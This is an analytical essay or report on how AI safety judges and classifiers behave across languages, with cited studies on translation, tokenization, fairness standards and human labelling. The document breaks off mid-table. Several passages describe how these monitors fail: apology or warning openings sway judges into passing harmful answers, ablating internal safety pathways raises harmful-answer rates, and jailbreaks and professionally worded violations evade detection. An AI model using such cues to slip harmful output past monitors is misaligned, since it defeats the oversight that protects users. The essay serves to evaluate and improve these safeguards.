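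| "If it is unclear whether the answer refers the person, mark it safe" | The translator leaves out the sentence | Names a dose and mentions a pharmacist in passing | Safe | Either |

Back-translation would probably reveal the missing default rule, but it is less reliable for checking how strong an obligation is. The Swahili *haipaswi* can mean "must not" or "should not", and a back-translator who knows that the text is a safety policy may choose the stronger phrase.

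Survey researchers have encountered a problem much like the one with "health worker". Mohler and colleagues describe a language in which the direct translation of "employees" covered only office staff, so the team used two words, "employees and workers". Connecting words can also cause problems. *Are We Asking the Same Questions in Different Contexts* (Mohamed, 2016) cites research showing that "and/or" can help English speakers, while the Spanish "y/o" can confuse Spanish speakers. In a safety policy, such a word can determine whether an answer has to meet one condition or two.

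Bilingual reviewers can certify the translation with the checklist that Weng and colleagues used for English rewordings, which includes obligations, exceptions and default decisions. Each reviewer should apply it clause by clause, working alone before the group discusses disagreements. The reviewers should also see an unchanged policy and one with a deliberate error, without knowing which is which. If they approve the one with the error, their approval of the real translation is weak evidence that it preserves the meaning.

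Reviewers should then show that people apply both versions the same way. As in Brislin's questionnaire test, the tester can randomly assign bilingual people to read either the English or the Swahili policy and have them all judge the same cases. If 90% of readers apply an exception in English and 60% do in Swahili, a test with about 32 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The cases should include ones like those in the table, not just obvious violations.

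It makes sense to test the judge with the translated policy only after that. If its verdicts change, the tester can use the method of Zhou, Yao and colleagues and translate one clause at a time while leaving the rest in English. If translating the exception changes many verdicts and translating the default rule changes none, reviewers can focus on the exception. But longer clauses put more Swahili into the policy, and a mixture of languages may itself confuse the judge. The tester should therefore retest any suspect clause in a fully translated policy, using two alternative Swahili wordings.

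In one study, translating a judge's instructions had little effect on its scores. Chung and Freienthal had a native speaker translate their scoring instructions into Estonian, and average scores changed by less than 0.05. But those instructions covered grammar and fluency, which makes them simpler than a policy with exceptions, and the judge may have relied on its own standard for good grammar instead.

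If no Swahili phrase matches an English clause, the tester can change the English. Brislin used the term decentering for this process, in which the translators revise both versions until they match. "Should avoid" might become "may do this only if the user asks", which is easier to translate and clearer in English. Harkness and Schoua-Glusberg, in *Questionnaires in Translation*, describe a related practice of translating a questionnaire while it is still a draft, to find problems in the original. Policy writers could do the same before they release a rule. If the English policy is already in use, any revision creates a new rule, so the tester has to run the English tests again too.

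## Why a judge's verdicts depend on language

A developer who finds that a judge treats English and Swahili differently needs to know why before trying to fix it. A judge that misunderstands Swahili slang needs a different fix from one that understands the slang but applies a looser rule. There is little direct evidence about the causes, because many of the relevant studies examine chatbots' answers or judges that score writing quality, and few isolate a single cause.

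### Two steps that can fail

Alloula and colleagues write a judge's verdict as

verdict = g(h(case), policy)

Here h is the first step, understanding the case, and g is the second, applying the policy. Suppose a Swahili answer names a dose of paracetamol and mentions a pharmacist in passing. If the judge mistakes this for a firm instruction to consult one, the error is in h. If it understands the remark correctly but accepts weaker referrals in Swahili than in English, the error is in g.

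The researchers tested 13 judges separately on understanding a request and applying the policy to it. Their multilingual test set has 779 requests that people wrote in French, Arabic, Korean or Japanese, so it contains no translation errors. About half of the requests require local knowledge, and the safe ones closely resemble unsafe ones. To test understanding, the researchers added a short explanation of a difficult term and kept the policy fixed. To test application, they kept the requests fixed and changed the policy. Because each language has its own requests, they couldn't count how often a verdict changes between languages, but testers could use both methods on translated copies of the same requests.

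A tester could also do the judge's first step, understanding the case, by adding a correct note in English to each one, such as "The answer names a dose for a particular child and only suggests consulting a pharmacist." Suppose 14 of 100 verdicts differ between English and Swahili without the notes. If only four differ with the notes, most of the difference came from how the judge understood the cases. If 13 still differ, most of it came from how the judge applied the policy. The English copies need the same notes, since a note might change the verdict in any language.

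A model can score well on knowledge tests in a language and still judge safety poorly in it. Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, had the best score on a Korean knowledge test but was the worst judge of the Korean requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first as a judge in Korean but seventh in Japanese. Still, scores on general and multilingual knowledge tests had an average correlation of 0.62 with judging performance on the multilingual set, so Alloula and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that multilingual knowledge does not predict safety judging. A correlation of that size would explain nearly 40% of the variation between judges, although the estimate is very uncertain because this analysis included only ten judges. Knowledge probably helps, but a developer still has to test each judge in each language.

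### Uneven training data

Language models are trained on far more English text than Swahili text. A judge trained on little Swahili may interpret a phrase's literal meaning correctly but misjudge how firm or rude it sounds. To isolate the effect of training data, a researcher could train a copy of a judge on more text in one language and check whether its judging improves only in that language.

Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) ran an experiment close to this one in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*. They tested judges that score answers from 1 to 5 in English, Spanish and Basque. Two of the judges were an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and Latxa, a version of Llama 3.1 adapted to Basque. The table gives the correlation between each judge's scores and the reference scores, before any training in judging.

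| Judge | English | Spanish | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Latxa | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.75 |

Adaptation to Basque almost doubled the correlation in Basque and lowered it in the other two languages. However, another table in the paper lists Latxa's correlation in Basque as 0.46, which would make the gain much smaller. The judges were scoring general quality, and a correlation does not measure how strict a judge is.

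Greater capability narrows the gap between languages but doesn't close it. GPT-5.2 had correlations of 0.84 in English, 0.82 in Spanish and 0.70 in Basque on the same test.

### Slang and local references

A judge may handle a language well but lack information about a new slang term or a local event. Researchers can test for this by explaining the term and checking whether the verdict changes.

Alloula and colleagues tested judges on 194 English requests containing terms or events from after July 2024, which is close to when many judges' training data ends. Adding explanations of these terms and events raised the average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%. Irrelevant explanations had little effect, so the improvement came from the information and not just from a longer prompt.

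On the multilingual requests, explaining local terms did not consistently help. Alloula and colleagues think most of the judges could already interpret the terms. This is supported by the fact that only about 3% of the words in these requests were missing from a large sample of web text, compared with 25% in the set with new terms. In both sets, judges were more likely to change a verdict when the request contained a rare word.

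The result therefore doesn't rule out slang as a cause in Swahili. French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese all have plenty of digital text, and a judge is more likely to lack local terms in a language with less. A tester who explains a local term should also explain its equivalent in the English copy, because an explanation can make any case clearer.

### Tokenization

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build the vocabulary from text that is mostly in English and other widely used languages, so words in other languages tend to break into more, shorter pieces. If the vocabulary has no way to represent a character, the tokenizer replaces it with an "unknown" token, and the judge receives no information about which character it was.

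In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) looked for this failure in 12 South Asian languages. They ran 5,000 prompts through two multilingual tokenizers, from IndicBERT and XLM-R, and found no unknown tokens in any language. This rules out very little, because neither tokenizer came from the judge or the chatbots in the study. Many current tokenizers can't produce unknown tokens anyway, because they can break any character into bytes.

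The main result of *IndicSafe* is about chatbots, though it is easy to mistake for a result about judges. Ten chatbots answered 500 prompts in each of 12 languages, and GPT-4o labelled every answer as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. The labels matched across all 12 languages for only 12.8% of prompts. Each chatbot wrote a new answer in each language, so many of the labels should have differed. Requiring all 12 labels to match is also strict. If each label independently matched the usual one 84% of the time, all 12 would match about 12% of the time. GPT-4o's errors contributed too, since it agreed only moderately with bilingual people on 3,000 answers (kappa of 0.64).

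Words that break into many tokens are a more plausible problem. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) trained a small safety classifier in 13 languages and tested it in others. On a machine-translated set of safe and unsafe conversations, the smaller version scored an F1 of 84.2 in English, 82.4 in Galician and 75.5 in Icelandic. They attribute the lower Icelandic score to the language's complex word forms, which break into many tokens. But Galician closely resembles Spanish, one of the training languages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tokenization.

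With an open-weight judge, a researcher could isolate the effect of fragmentation by changing the tokens without changing the text. Most tokenizers can represent an English word as one token or as several shorter ones. The researcher would split the English cases into as many tokens per word as the Swahili copies have, then run the judge on them again. Models rarely see common English words split this way, so the test would probably exaggerate the effect. If the verdicts still stayed the same, fragmentation would be an unlikely cause of the differences between languages.

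### Text that sounds translated

Translated text often keeps English word order and phrasing. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* that GPT-4o tends to favour such text. They took 200 human-written answers in each of 30 languages and made a second version of each by machine back-translation. They then asked GPT-4o to choose the better version in each pair, showing it the pair in both orders. When it made the same choice both times, it chose the back-translated version more often in languages with less digital text.

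Zhang, Chen and colleagues looked for an explanation by measuring how closely a model's internal representation of a text resembles its representation of English, and how easily the model can predict the text from an English translation. GPT-4o favoured machine versions more when they scored higher than the human text on either measure. These are correlations, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't trace the preference to particular training data.

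If safety judges are also more accurate on translated text, tests with translated copies will underestimate errors on messages that Swahili speakers write themselves. Bansal and Mishra's results are consistent with this. Their larger classifier had an F1 score of 57 on naturally collected cultural content, compared with averages of 83 to 86 on machine-translated tests in 11 languages with less available text. But the tests differ in subject matter as well as style, which could explain some of the gap.

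To separate them, a tester could ask a Swahili speaker to rewrite each translated case naturally without changing its content. Bilingual reviewers would confirm that both versions deserve the same verdict, and the judge would then read both. Correcting errors in a translation is a weaker test, since the result may still sound translated. Zubiaga and colleagues had professional translators correct one of their test sets, and the corrections did not systematically change how the judges compared with one another.

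Mistranslations and cultural gaps can change which verdict is right, so they are different problems from a judge applying different rules across languages. In Zhang and colleagues' study of chatbots, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in item gaps, though severe errors affected some of the largest gaps.

### The trained safety boundary

A judge can understand a case and still ignore the policy. During safety training, models learn which content their developers consider unsafe, and a judge may keep applying that standard whatever policy it receives.

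Alloula and colleagues wrote two new policies to test this. One classified all mentions of self-harm as safe and all mentions of sexual content as unsafe. The other classified any mention of a harmful subject as unsafe, even neutral information. The judges changed about a third as many verdicts as these policies required.

General trouble with following instructions doesn't explain the result. Under an absurd policy that banned only ball sports, most judges were over 95% accurate on texts about sports and other harmless subjects. When the same policy required judges to label harmful requests safe, the Claude models and a few others misjudged 15 to 45% of them.

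The researchers then removed the word "unsafe" and asked judges to sort requests into categories 1 and 2, using the same definitions. The judges changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the new policies, so the association with safety appears to make them less likely to change a verdict. Accuracy rose under the new policies in eight of ten comparisons. But in one of the other two, where judges applied the stricter policy to chatbot answers in the multilingual set, it fell from 68% to 49%, about the same as guessing.

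A learned boundary causes differences between languages only if it varies by language. It could vary, since most safety training is in English. Alloula and colleagues report responses to the new policies for all four languages together, so their results don't show whether it does. A tester could run the experiment on English cases and their Swahili translations, once with the labels "safe" and "unsafe" and once with 1 and 2. If the gap between languages is smaller with the numbers, the learned boundary is probably part of the cause.

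### The language of instructions and reasoning

Much of judges' training in following instructions is in English, so a translated policy may be harder for them to apply even if the translation is perfect. Zubiaga and colleagues gave judges answers in Spanish and Basque, with the scoring rubric either in English or in the language of the answer. English rubrics worked better on the first test set. Judges also trained with English rubrics reached a correlation of 0.73 with the reference scores, compared with 0.56 for judges trained with translated ones.

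The advantage disappeared on a second test set, which had human scores and a different style of rubric. There, the correlations were similar for most combinations of rubric languages. Judges trained with English rubrics gave more scores of 1 and 5 and made larger errors. The first test set came from the same procedure as the training data, so part of the original advantage probably came from familiarity with that kind of rubric.

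These findings don't justify using English policies everywhere. In the *UbuntuGuard* tests, translating the policy hurt some judges and helped another.

The language a judge reasons in may affect its verdicts separately from the language of the policy. To test this, a tester would keep the case and the policy fixed and change only the language of reasoning. The judge has to write its reasoning before the verdict, since an explanation written afterwards can't affect it. The tester should also check that the judge reasoned in the requested language. Using English and Swahili for both the policy and the reasoning gives four combinations for each case. If verdicts change with the language of reasoning under both policies, a poor translation of the policy can't be the whole explanation.

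### Apologies and other surface cues

Safe answers often start with an apology or a warning, so a judge may learn to treat these phrases as signs of safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested this by adding "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" to the start of answers and leaving the rest unchanged. They asked 11 judges whether the original or the altered answer was safer, though the correct verdict was a tie.

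Most judges favoured the version with the apology. GPT-4 Turbo chose it over the original by a margin of 97 percentage points, while Command R favoured the original by 49 points and Command R Plus was almost unaffected. When judges compared answers from two different chatbots, adding apologies to one chatbot's answers had a smaller effect, changing its win rate by at most 15 points. All of these judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the effect sizes may not apply to current models. The finding more likely to hold is that judges that agreed more with people weren't necessarily less sensitive to such cues.

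Surface cues could easily affect a judge differently in each language, though Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant didn't compare languages. A judge's training data probably contains far more refusals that begin with "I'm sorry" than with *samahani*, the Swahili equivalent. Suppose the judge flags 80% of a set of harmful answers in both languages, and adding an apology lowers the rate to 60% in English but only to 78% in Swahili. The judge now looks stricter in Swahili, mainly because the apology made its English verdicts worse.

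To isolate the cause in the same experiment, the tester adds the cue to both copies, measures the change in each language and subtracts one change from the other, which gives 20 − 2 = 18 points in this example. For the dosage policy, the cue could be an opening such as "This is not medical advice", which doesn't tell the parent to check with anyone. A cue may have a different effect at the beginning of an answer than at the end, so it should be in the same position in both languages.

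### Safety features inside the model

A model may recognise a harmful request in Swahili without activating the internal features that lead to a refusal. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for such features in three chatbots with 8 to 9 billion parameters. They identified neurons that contributed to refusing harmful requests but not to answering ordinary ones, and traced the connections between them from layer to layer. The resulting "safety pathways" for English overlapped only partly with those for each of nine other languages.

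To test whether the overlap matters, researchers replaced the activity of the shared pathways with its average on harmless requests. In Qwen3-8B, the rate of harmful answers in languages other than English rose from 33% to 92% on one test. Disabling an equal number of random connections had almost no effect. In Llama 3.1, the rate rose from 31% to 53%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the pathways' activity directly.

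Disabling all of Qwen's pathways in a language, including the shared ones, raised the rate to only 83%, so the contributions of individual pathways don't simply add up. Miao and colleagues also argue that poor understanding isn't the cause, because a chatbot could answer a general-knowledge question in the language in which it failed to refuse. That is weak evidence, since a harmful request can be much harder to understand than a simple factual question.

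More importantly, the study concerns refusals, whereas a judge labels harmful text and may use different features to do so. With an open-weight judge, researchers could train a probe, a simple classifier, to detect harm from the judge's internal activity on English cases, then apply it to the Swahili copies. If the probe separates harmful from harmless Swahili cases better than the judge's verdicts do, the judge has relevant information that it doesn't use. To test whether this causes the wrong verdicts, researchers could copy the activity the probe relies on from the English case to the Swahili one and see whether the verdict changes.

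### Repairs as experiments

If a repair removes the suspected cause of a disagreement between verdicts in two languages and the verdicts then agree, that is evidence that the suspected cause was responsible. But most repairs change several things at once, and some make a judge look consistent without making it more accurate.

| Repair | Cause it tests | Main cost | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
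| Translate cases into English | Difficulty with the language of the case | A translation of every message, which adds delay | Tone or threats that the translation loses |
| Keep the instructions in English | Difficulty with a translated policy | Local reviewers have to work with an English rule | Differences from the Swahili policy that staff and users read |
| Fine-tune in several languages | Too little practice at judging in those languages | Labelled data, and possibly worse results in English | An English standard in the training labels |
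| Use a panel of judges | Errors peculiar to one model | Several times the computing cost | Errors that all the judges share |
| Set a threshold for each language | A shift in strictness | Labelled cases in every language | A loss of discrimination |

### Translating cases into English

Translating cases into English can help with several problems, including poor understanding, words split into fragments and a safety boundary that works best in English, so better verdicts don't identify the cause. A tester can learn more by showing the judge each Swahili case alone, its English translation alone, and both together. If adding the translation corrects the verdicts, the judge probably didn't understand the Swahili. If the verdicts improve only when the Swahili is removed, its presence may be affecting how the judge applies the policy.

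The closest published comparison is in *CREST*, where Bansal and Mishra tested their classifiers on the *IndicSafe* prompts in South Asian languages and in English. F1 was about 3 points higher in English for both the smaller classifier (83.7 against 80.5) and the larger one (84.9 against 81.8). Bansal and Mishra describe the English prompts as translations, but Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, who created *IndicSafe*, say they wrote the prompts in English and then had native speakers translate them. The 3-point gap may therefore reflect what the prompts lost when they were translated from English, rather than what a live system would gain by translating messages into English.

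In live use, the translator also becomes part of the safety system. If it turns a veiled Swahili threat into a harmless English sentence, the judge will pass the message, and the verdict will look correct to anyone who reads only the translation. Keeping the original message with the translation at least lets a Swahili speaker find the error later.

### Fine-tuning in one or several languages

Zubiaga and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter judges on examples in one language or in all three, keeping the rubrics in English. The correlations with the reference scores were:

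| Training language | English | Spanish | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Spanish | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Basque | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| All three | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

Training in all three languages instead of only English reduced the gap between English and Basque from 0.20 to 0.03. Most of the reduction came from a gain in Basque, and the rest from a loss in English. The combined training set was three times as large, so the extra data may account for some of the gain.

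A judge model's ability in a language may matter more than being trained on judging examples in that language. Latxa, the model adapted to Basque, reached a correlation of 0.76 in Basque after training on English examples, while Llama reached 0.72 after training on Basque ones. This suggests that a developer with a small budget should start with a model that already handles the language well.

Fine-tuning can also make a judge less accurate. On the test set with human scores, training lowered a 70-billion-parameter judge's correlation with those scores from 0.59 to 0.44 in English and from 0.42 to 0.34 in Basque. The gap between the languages narrowed only because the English correlation fell further. The judge also gave top scores more often as training continued. A developer who measured only consistency between languages could mistake these changes for an improvement.

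Evidence suggests that multilingual training helps safety classifiers. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) compares several classifiers on chatbot answers. WildGuard, trained on English data, had an F1 score of 74.5 in English and 44.4 in Arabic. PolyGuard, whose training data include translations of WildGuard's, scored 77.7 and 77.2. However, the two classifiers are built on different base models, and the test set comes from the PolyGuard project.

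Training a classifier in a related language may work almost as well as training it in the target language. A version of *CREST* trained only on Hindi examples had an average F1 score of 86.1 in Sindhi, compared with 85.6 for one trained on Sindhi itself. In Assamese, training on the language itself gave a score less than a point higher. But these averages can hide differences in strictness. On HarmBench, which contains only harmful requests, the smaller version of the main *CREST* classifier scored 81 in English and 91 in Javanese, which implies that it missed about 32% of the English requests and 16% of the Javanese ones. On the set that also contained safe conversations, it scored 84 in English and 80 in Javanese. Both results would follow if the classifier is stricter in Javanese and raises more false alarms there.

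Another problem is that developers often carry English labels over to translated training data. *CultureGuard* (2025) describes a filter that translates each example back into English, relabels it with an English classifier, and keeps it only if the label is unchanged. The filter removes many bad translations, but it can't detect examples that are harmless in English and offensive in the other language. It may also discard good translations because their wording changes slightly when they are translated back.

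Testing on translated data can then make the judge look better than it is. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports the same score, 86.1, on its own multilingual test and on PolyGuard's, and presents the match as reassuring. But both tests consist of translated English safety data, so they could miss the same failures. *BabelSafe* instead builds its cases from regional AI regulations in their original languages.

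### Panels and thresholds

A panel of judges helps if the members make different errors. If three judges are each wrong about 20% of Swahili cases and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time. If they all misunderstand the same euphemisms, the vote is still wrong 20% of the time. The improvement from voting therefore roughly indicates how many errors the judges share.

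Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that panels of judges agreed more with people and were less sensitive to surface cues, though these cues still affected even the best panels. In Fu and Liu's multilingual tests, voting usually beat the least consistent judge but often did not beat the most consistent one. Developers should therefore compare a panel with its best member, which also costs less to run than the whole panel.

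Setting a separate threshold for each language corrects a difference in strictness, whatever caused it. As the earlier Hindi example showed, it can't make the judge better at telling violations from acceptable content. Comparing false-alarm rates distinguishes the two problems. If the rates match once the thresholds make the judge catch the same share of violations in each language, the problem was a difference in strictness.

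This repair requires scores, not just verdicts, and labelled cases in every language. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 5% with a standard error of 1 percentage point takes about 475 harmless cases per language, and measuring the missed-harm rate takes a similar set of violations. Both sets should include messages written by native speakers, because a threshold that works for translated text may be wrong for text originally written in the language.

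Choosing thresholds that flag the same share of live messages in each language avoids the labelling, but it causes errors when violation rates differ between languages. If 2% of English messages and 1% of Swahili messages break the policy, a perfect judge would flag twice the share of messages in English. Forcing the flag rates to match would make the judge miss violations in English or flag harmless messages in Swahili.

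## What would count as a fair standard across languages

A developer has to decide what the thresholds should make equal across languages before setting a separate one for each. At least six standards are defensible, and a judge that meets one will often fail another.

### Six candidate standards

The most intuitive standard is that a message and its faithful translation should get the same verdict. It requires no labels, and any user can understand it. But a judge that passes every message would meet it, and sometimes the two versions should get different verdicts.

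Equal strictness means the judge has the same threshold in every language. This describes the judge alone, so it doesn't change with the mix of messages people send. A rubric that passes a test of scalar invariance comes close to meeting this standard. However, wrong verdicts harm users, and a judge with equal thresholds can still make more of them in Swahili if its curve is flatter there.

Requiring equal missed-harm and false-alarm rates across languages addresses both kinds of error directly. But error rates also depend on who labelled the cases and how hard the cases are. If most English violations are blatant and most Swahili ones are subtle, a perfectly consistent judge will miss a larger share of the Swahili violations.

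People who act on a judge's flags may care most that a flagged message is equally likely to break the policy in every language. If a moderator suspends accounts after a flag, the flag should be equally good evidence against an English speaker and a Swahili speaker. But that likelihood depends heavily on how common violations are in each language, which the judge doesn't control.

Requiring a minimum level of performance in every language, such as missing no more than 10% of violations, prevents a developer from achieving equality by making the English judge worse. When Zubiaga and colleagues trained their largest judge, for example, the gap between English and Basque narrowed only because the judge got worse faster in English. But a minimum still allows large gaps between languages that meet it, and a developer might respond to a high minimum by withdrawing the product from languages where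 the judge falls short.

Finally, the standard could be that verdicts match local speakers' judgments or local law. Local speakers know what words mean and how much they hurt. But speakers disagree with each other, a majority may see nothing wrong with insulting a minority, and some laws forbid criticism of the government.

### How the standards conflict

Suppose a judge has the same error rates in English and Swahili, catching 90% of violations and flagging 5% of permitted messages in each language. Suppose also that 10% of English messages break the policy, compared with 2% of Swahili messages.

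| Per 1,000 messages | Violations | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| Swahili | 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |

A moderator who suspended every flagged account would be wrong a third of the time in English and nearly three quarters of the time in Swahili. The developer could make flags equally reliable in both languages by raising the Swahili threshold. But if the judge were no better than before at telling violations from permitted messages, the higher threshold would let it catch only about 68% of Swahili violations.

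Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, gives the general relation, using scores that predict whether defendants will reoffend. For a judge, it is

false-alarm rate = [h / (1 − h)] × [(1 − r) / r] × (1 − missed-harm rate)

where h is the share of cases that are harmful and r is the share of flags that are right. If h differs between languages, then the false-alarm rate, the missed-harm rate and r can't all be equal unless the judge makes no false alarms. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove a similar result for graded risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Their three fairness conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same underlying rate.

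Equal strictness can conflict with equal error rates even when violations are equally common. Suppose a judge uses a threshold of 0 in both English and Swahili, and permitted messages have a latent harm of −2 in both. If violations have a latent harm of 2 in English and 1 in Swahili, the judge misses 12% of violations in English and 27% in Swahili. Lowering the Swahili threshold to −1 reduces missed violations in Swahili to 12% but raises false alarms there from 12% to 27%.

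The choice therefore depends on the judge's job. Equal strictness matters most for a judge that grades chatbots, because a lenient judge makes a chatbot look safer than it is. For a filter in a live product, error rates and a minimum level matter more. If flags lead to penalties, the operator also needs to know how often flags are correct in each language. Where they are often wrong, a person should review them before anyone acts on them, which protects users without making the judge miss more violations.

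### Three hard cases

In many Spanish-speaking countries, people affectionately call a friend or partner *gordo* ("fat one"). The literal English translation, "fatty", is an insult. Under a policy against insulting users, a judge should pass the Spanish message and flag the English one. This is consistent with the standard of equal verdicts, because the two messages differ in latent harm and so aren't a matched pair. But someone has to notice the difference, because an automatic check of meaning may miss it.

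Alcohol poses a different problem. Suppose a policy forbids helping users break the law where they live, and a user asks how to order wine for a party. Lebanon produces and sells wine, while Saudi Arabia bans alcohol for almost everyone.

| User's location | Question in Arabic | Question in English |
|---|---|---|
| Beirut | Permitted | Permitted |
| Riyadh | Violation | Violation |

The right verdict depends on the user's location, not the language. A judge that infers norms from language will wrongly refuse an Arabic speaker in Beirut by assuming Saudi norms, and wrongly help an English speaker in Riyadh by assuming Western ones. If the judge doesn't know where the user is, the policy needs a default that is the same in both languages.

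Copyright law can differ between countries that share a language. T. S. Eliot died in 1965, and Canadian copyright in *The Waste Land* expired on 1 January 2016, as Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, a report by government AI institutes. British copyright lasts until the end of 2035, so a chatbot that reproduces the poem may infringe copyright in London but not in Toronto. The institutes encountered this problem in a Cantonese test, when an annotator in Canada found that prompts meant to elicit a violation no longer did so under Canadian law.

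A judge should give the same verdict in every language when the policy, the meaning and the relevant facts are the same. The meaning may change with the language, but the judge shouldn't infer the user's country from it.

### One policy or local policies

A universal policy makes results comparable and keeps a government from weakening its citizens' protection, but it also applies its writers' assumptions in places where they may not fit. *BabelSafe* instead uses rules that a language model extracted from 17 regional regulatory sources for 13 language settings.

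The resulting policies differ in size. The Chinese sources produced 157 rules in 29 categories, and the Turkish draft bill produced 10 rules in 6. The Dutch, Italian and Spanish rules all come from the EU AI Act, but the model sorted them into 10, 13 and 9 categories. Equal scores in two languages on this benchmark wouldn't show that a judge applies the same rule in both, because the rules differ.

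Tying each language to one country also repeats the alcohol problem. The Arabic rules come from Saudi Arabia, and the Spanish rules come from Spain, although most Spanish speakers live in the Americas. Some of the sources aren't in force. President Trump revoked the American executive order in January 2025, and Canada's proposed AI act lapsed the same month. The developers acknowledge that the sources have different legal statuses and describe them as documented policy settings for evaluation.

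Many of the rules govern how companies build and run AI systems, such as requirements for human oversight, rather than what a chatbot may say. This helps explain why judges with a general policy did so badly. When queries hid violations in professional language, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, one of these judges, caught 4% of them. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard model, which received the relevant rule with each query, caught 72%. The two judges differ in other ways, but it is unreasonable to expect a judge to enforce a local rule it wasn't given.

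A reasonable compromise is a common core of rules, with added clauses that depend on the user's location. To test it, a developer could give the judge the Saudi clauses and the same cases in Arabic and English, then do the same with the Lebanese clauses. Verdicts should change when the clauses change, but each set of clauses should produce the same verdicts in both languages.

### Human labels as the reference

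Any standard based on error rates needs correct labels, which usually come from people. The joint exercise shows how hard it is to get comparable labels in many languages. Institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK gave prompts in ten languages to two open-weight chatbots, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal, and people then labelled the same answers.

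The judge's labels differed from the human ones in more than 5% of cases in six languages:

| Language | Discrepancy between judge and people |
|---|---|
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

In English, Swahili, Malay and Cantonese, the discrepancy was 5% or less. These figures probably combine disagreements about safety with disagreements about what counts as a refusal, so they are not a reliable ranking of how well the judge handles each language. In French, the judge and the annotators agreed on acceptability in 97% of cases, and most of their disagreements concerned refusals. In Swahili, the judge labelled an answer beginning "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as not a refusal.

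The test sets also differed, because the Cantonese and Farsi tests didn't include jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a chatbot into ignoring its rules. In the non-English languages where the institutes tested them, jailbreaks caused more discrepancies than any other category, so the Cantonese and Farsi figures may look better without them. Many answers also weren't in the language being tested. One chatbot answered over 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, so the Telugu figure partly measures how the judge reads English.

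A discrepancy rate also hides the direction of the errors. The Japanese institute published full counts for 800 answers to one set of prompts:

| Chatbot | Answers | Unacceptable according to people | Of these, passed by the judge | Agreement on acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 400 | 81 | 40 (49%) | 90% |
| Model 2 | 400 | 30 | 19 (63%) | 95% |

The judge agreed with people at least 90% of the time and flagged no answers that people had accepted, but it missed about half of the unacceptable ones. Across all languages, its most common error was to pass an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. In one case, a user asked about testing the DNA in a named person's hair. The chatbot explained what the test required and recommended consulting a professional. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning.

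Each set of results comes from a single run, although Vij and colleagues checked a few languages for consistency first. They don't name the judge, and the two chatbots are several generations old. The figures are better evidence about the difficulties of multilingual testing than about current judges.

### Whether human raters are comparable

A difference between the judge and human annotators could come from the judge or from the annotators. Suppose Japanese annotators are 1 logit stricter than English ones, and the judge is equally strict in both languages. Measured against each language's annotators, the judge will look 1 logit more lenient in Japanese than in English.

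The joint exercise gives several reasons to worry that human labels don't reflect the same standard in every language. One person labelled all the Farsi answers, and one person labelled all the Telugu ones. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw an answer again. When French and English annotators read similar answers about disabling copyright protection in a "digital war", the French annotator considered the details usable and the English one didn't.

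Annotators also interpreted the guidelines differently. The Cantonese annotator accepted an answer explaining how to make fake videos of a public figure because it carried a warning and the guidelines seemed to allow it. In the DNA example, the annotator rejected the answer despite its warnings. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the differences between English and other-language labels to real differences between the answers, but up to a fifth may come from the annotators.

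In Japan, the annotators could see the judge's verdicts while they worked. This may have made them more likely to agree with the judge, so its true missed-harm rate could be even higher. Seeing the verdicts could also help explain why the annotators never overruled a flag.

Each national team could label a shared set of answers along with its own, so that raters can be compared. Randomly assigning bilingual people to one language version of the shared answers, as in Brislin's questionnaire test, would show whether the language alone changes human verdicts. The many-facet Rasch model could then estimate each rater's strictness. Bilingual people may not be typical speakers, so some raters who speak only the local language should also label the translated version.

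Even carefully made labels don't always match people's individual judgments. In *BabelSafe*, ten people per language read each of 20 answers near the boundary of a rule. Their individual verdicts matched the benchmark's label 72.6% of the time on average, with rates for each language between 69.5% and 75.0%. The narrow range suggests that the task was about equally hard in every language, but it doesn't show that the raters were equally strict, because two groups can match the labels equally often while making opposite errors. The low overall agreement also makes 95% agreement with individual people an unrealistic target for a judge on such cases.

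Labels depend on the policy as well as the rater. The company Astroware reviewed 1,420 apparent errors by its HaloGuard classifiers on English benchmarks. It concluded that the benchmark label was wrong in 731 cases, including one where "Tell me a joke about men" was labeled harmful. Correcting these labels lowered the smaller classifier's missed-harm rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. Some of the corrections are plainly reasonable, but Astroware was judging its own product by its own policy. A fair comparison across languages would need an independent review of the errors in each language.

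### Reporting error rates by language

*HaloGuard 1.0* is nonetheless a useful example of reporting, because it gives false alarms and missed harm separately for groups of languages. These are the results for the smaller classifier on a multilingual test of prompts:

| Languages | False alarms | Missed harm |
|---|---|---|
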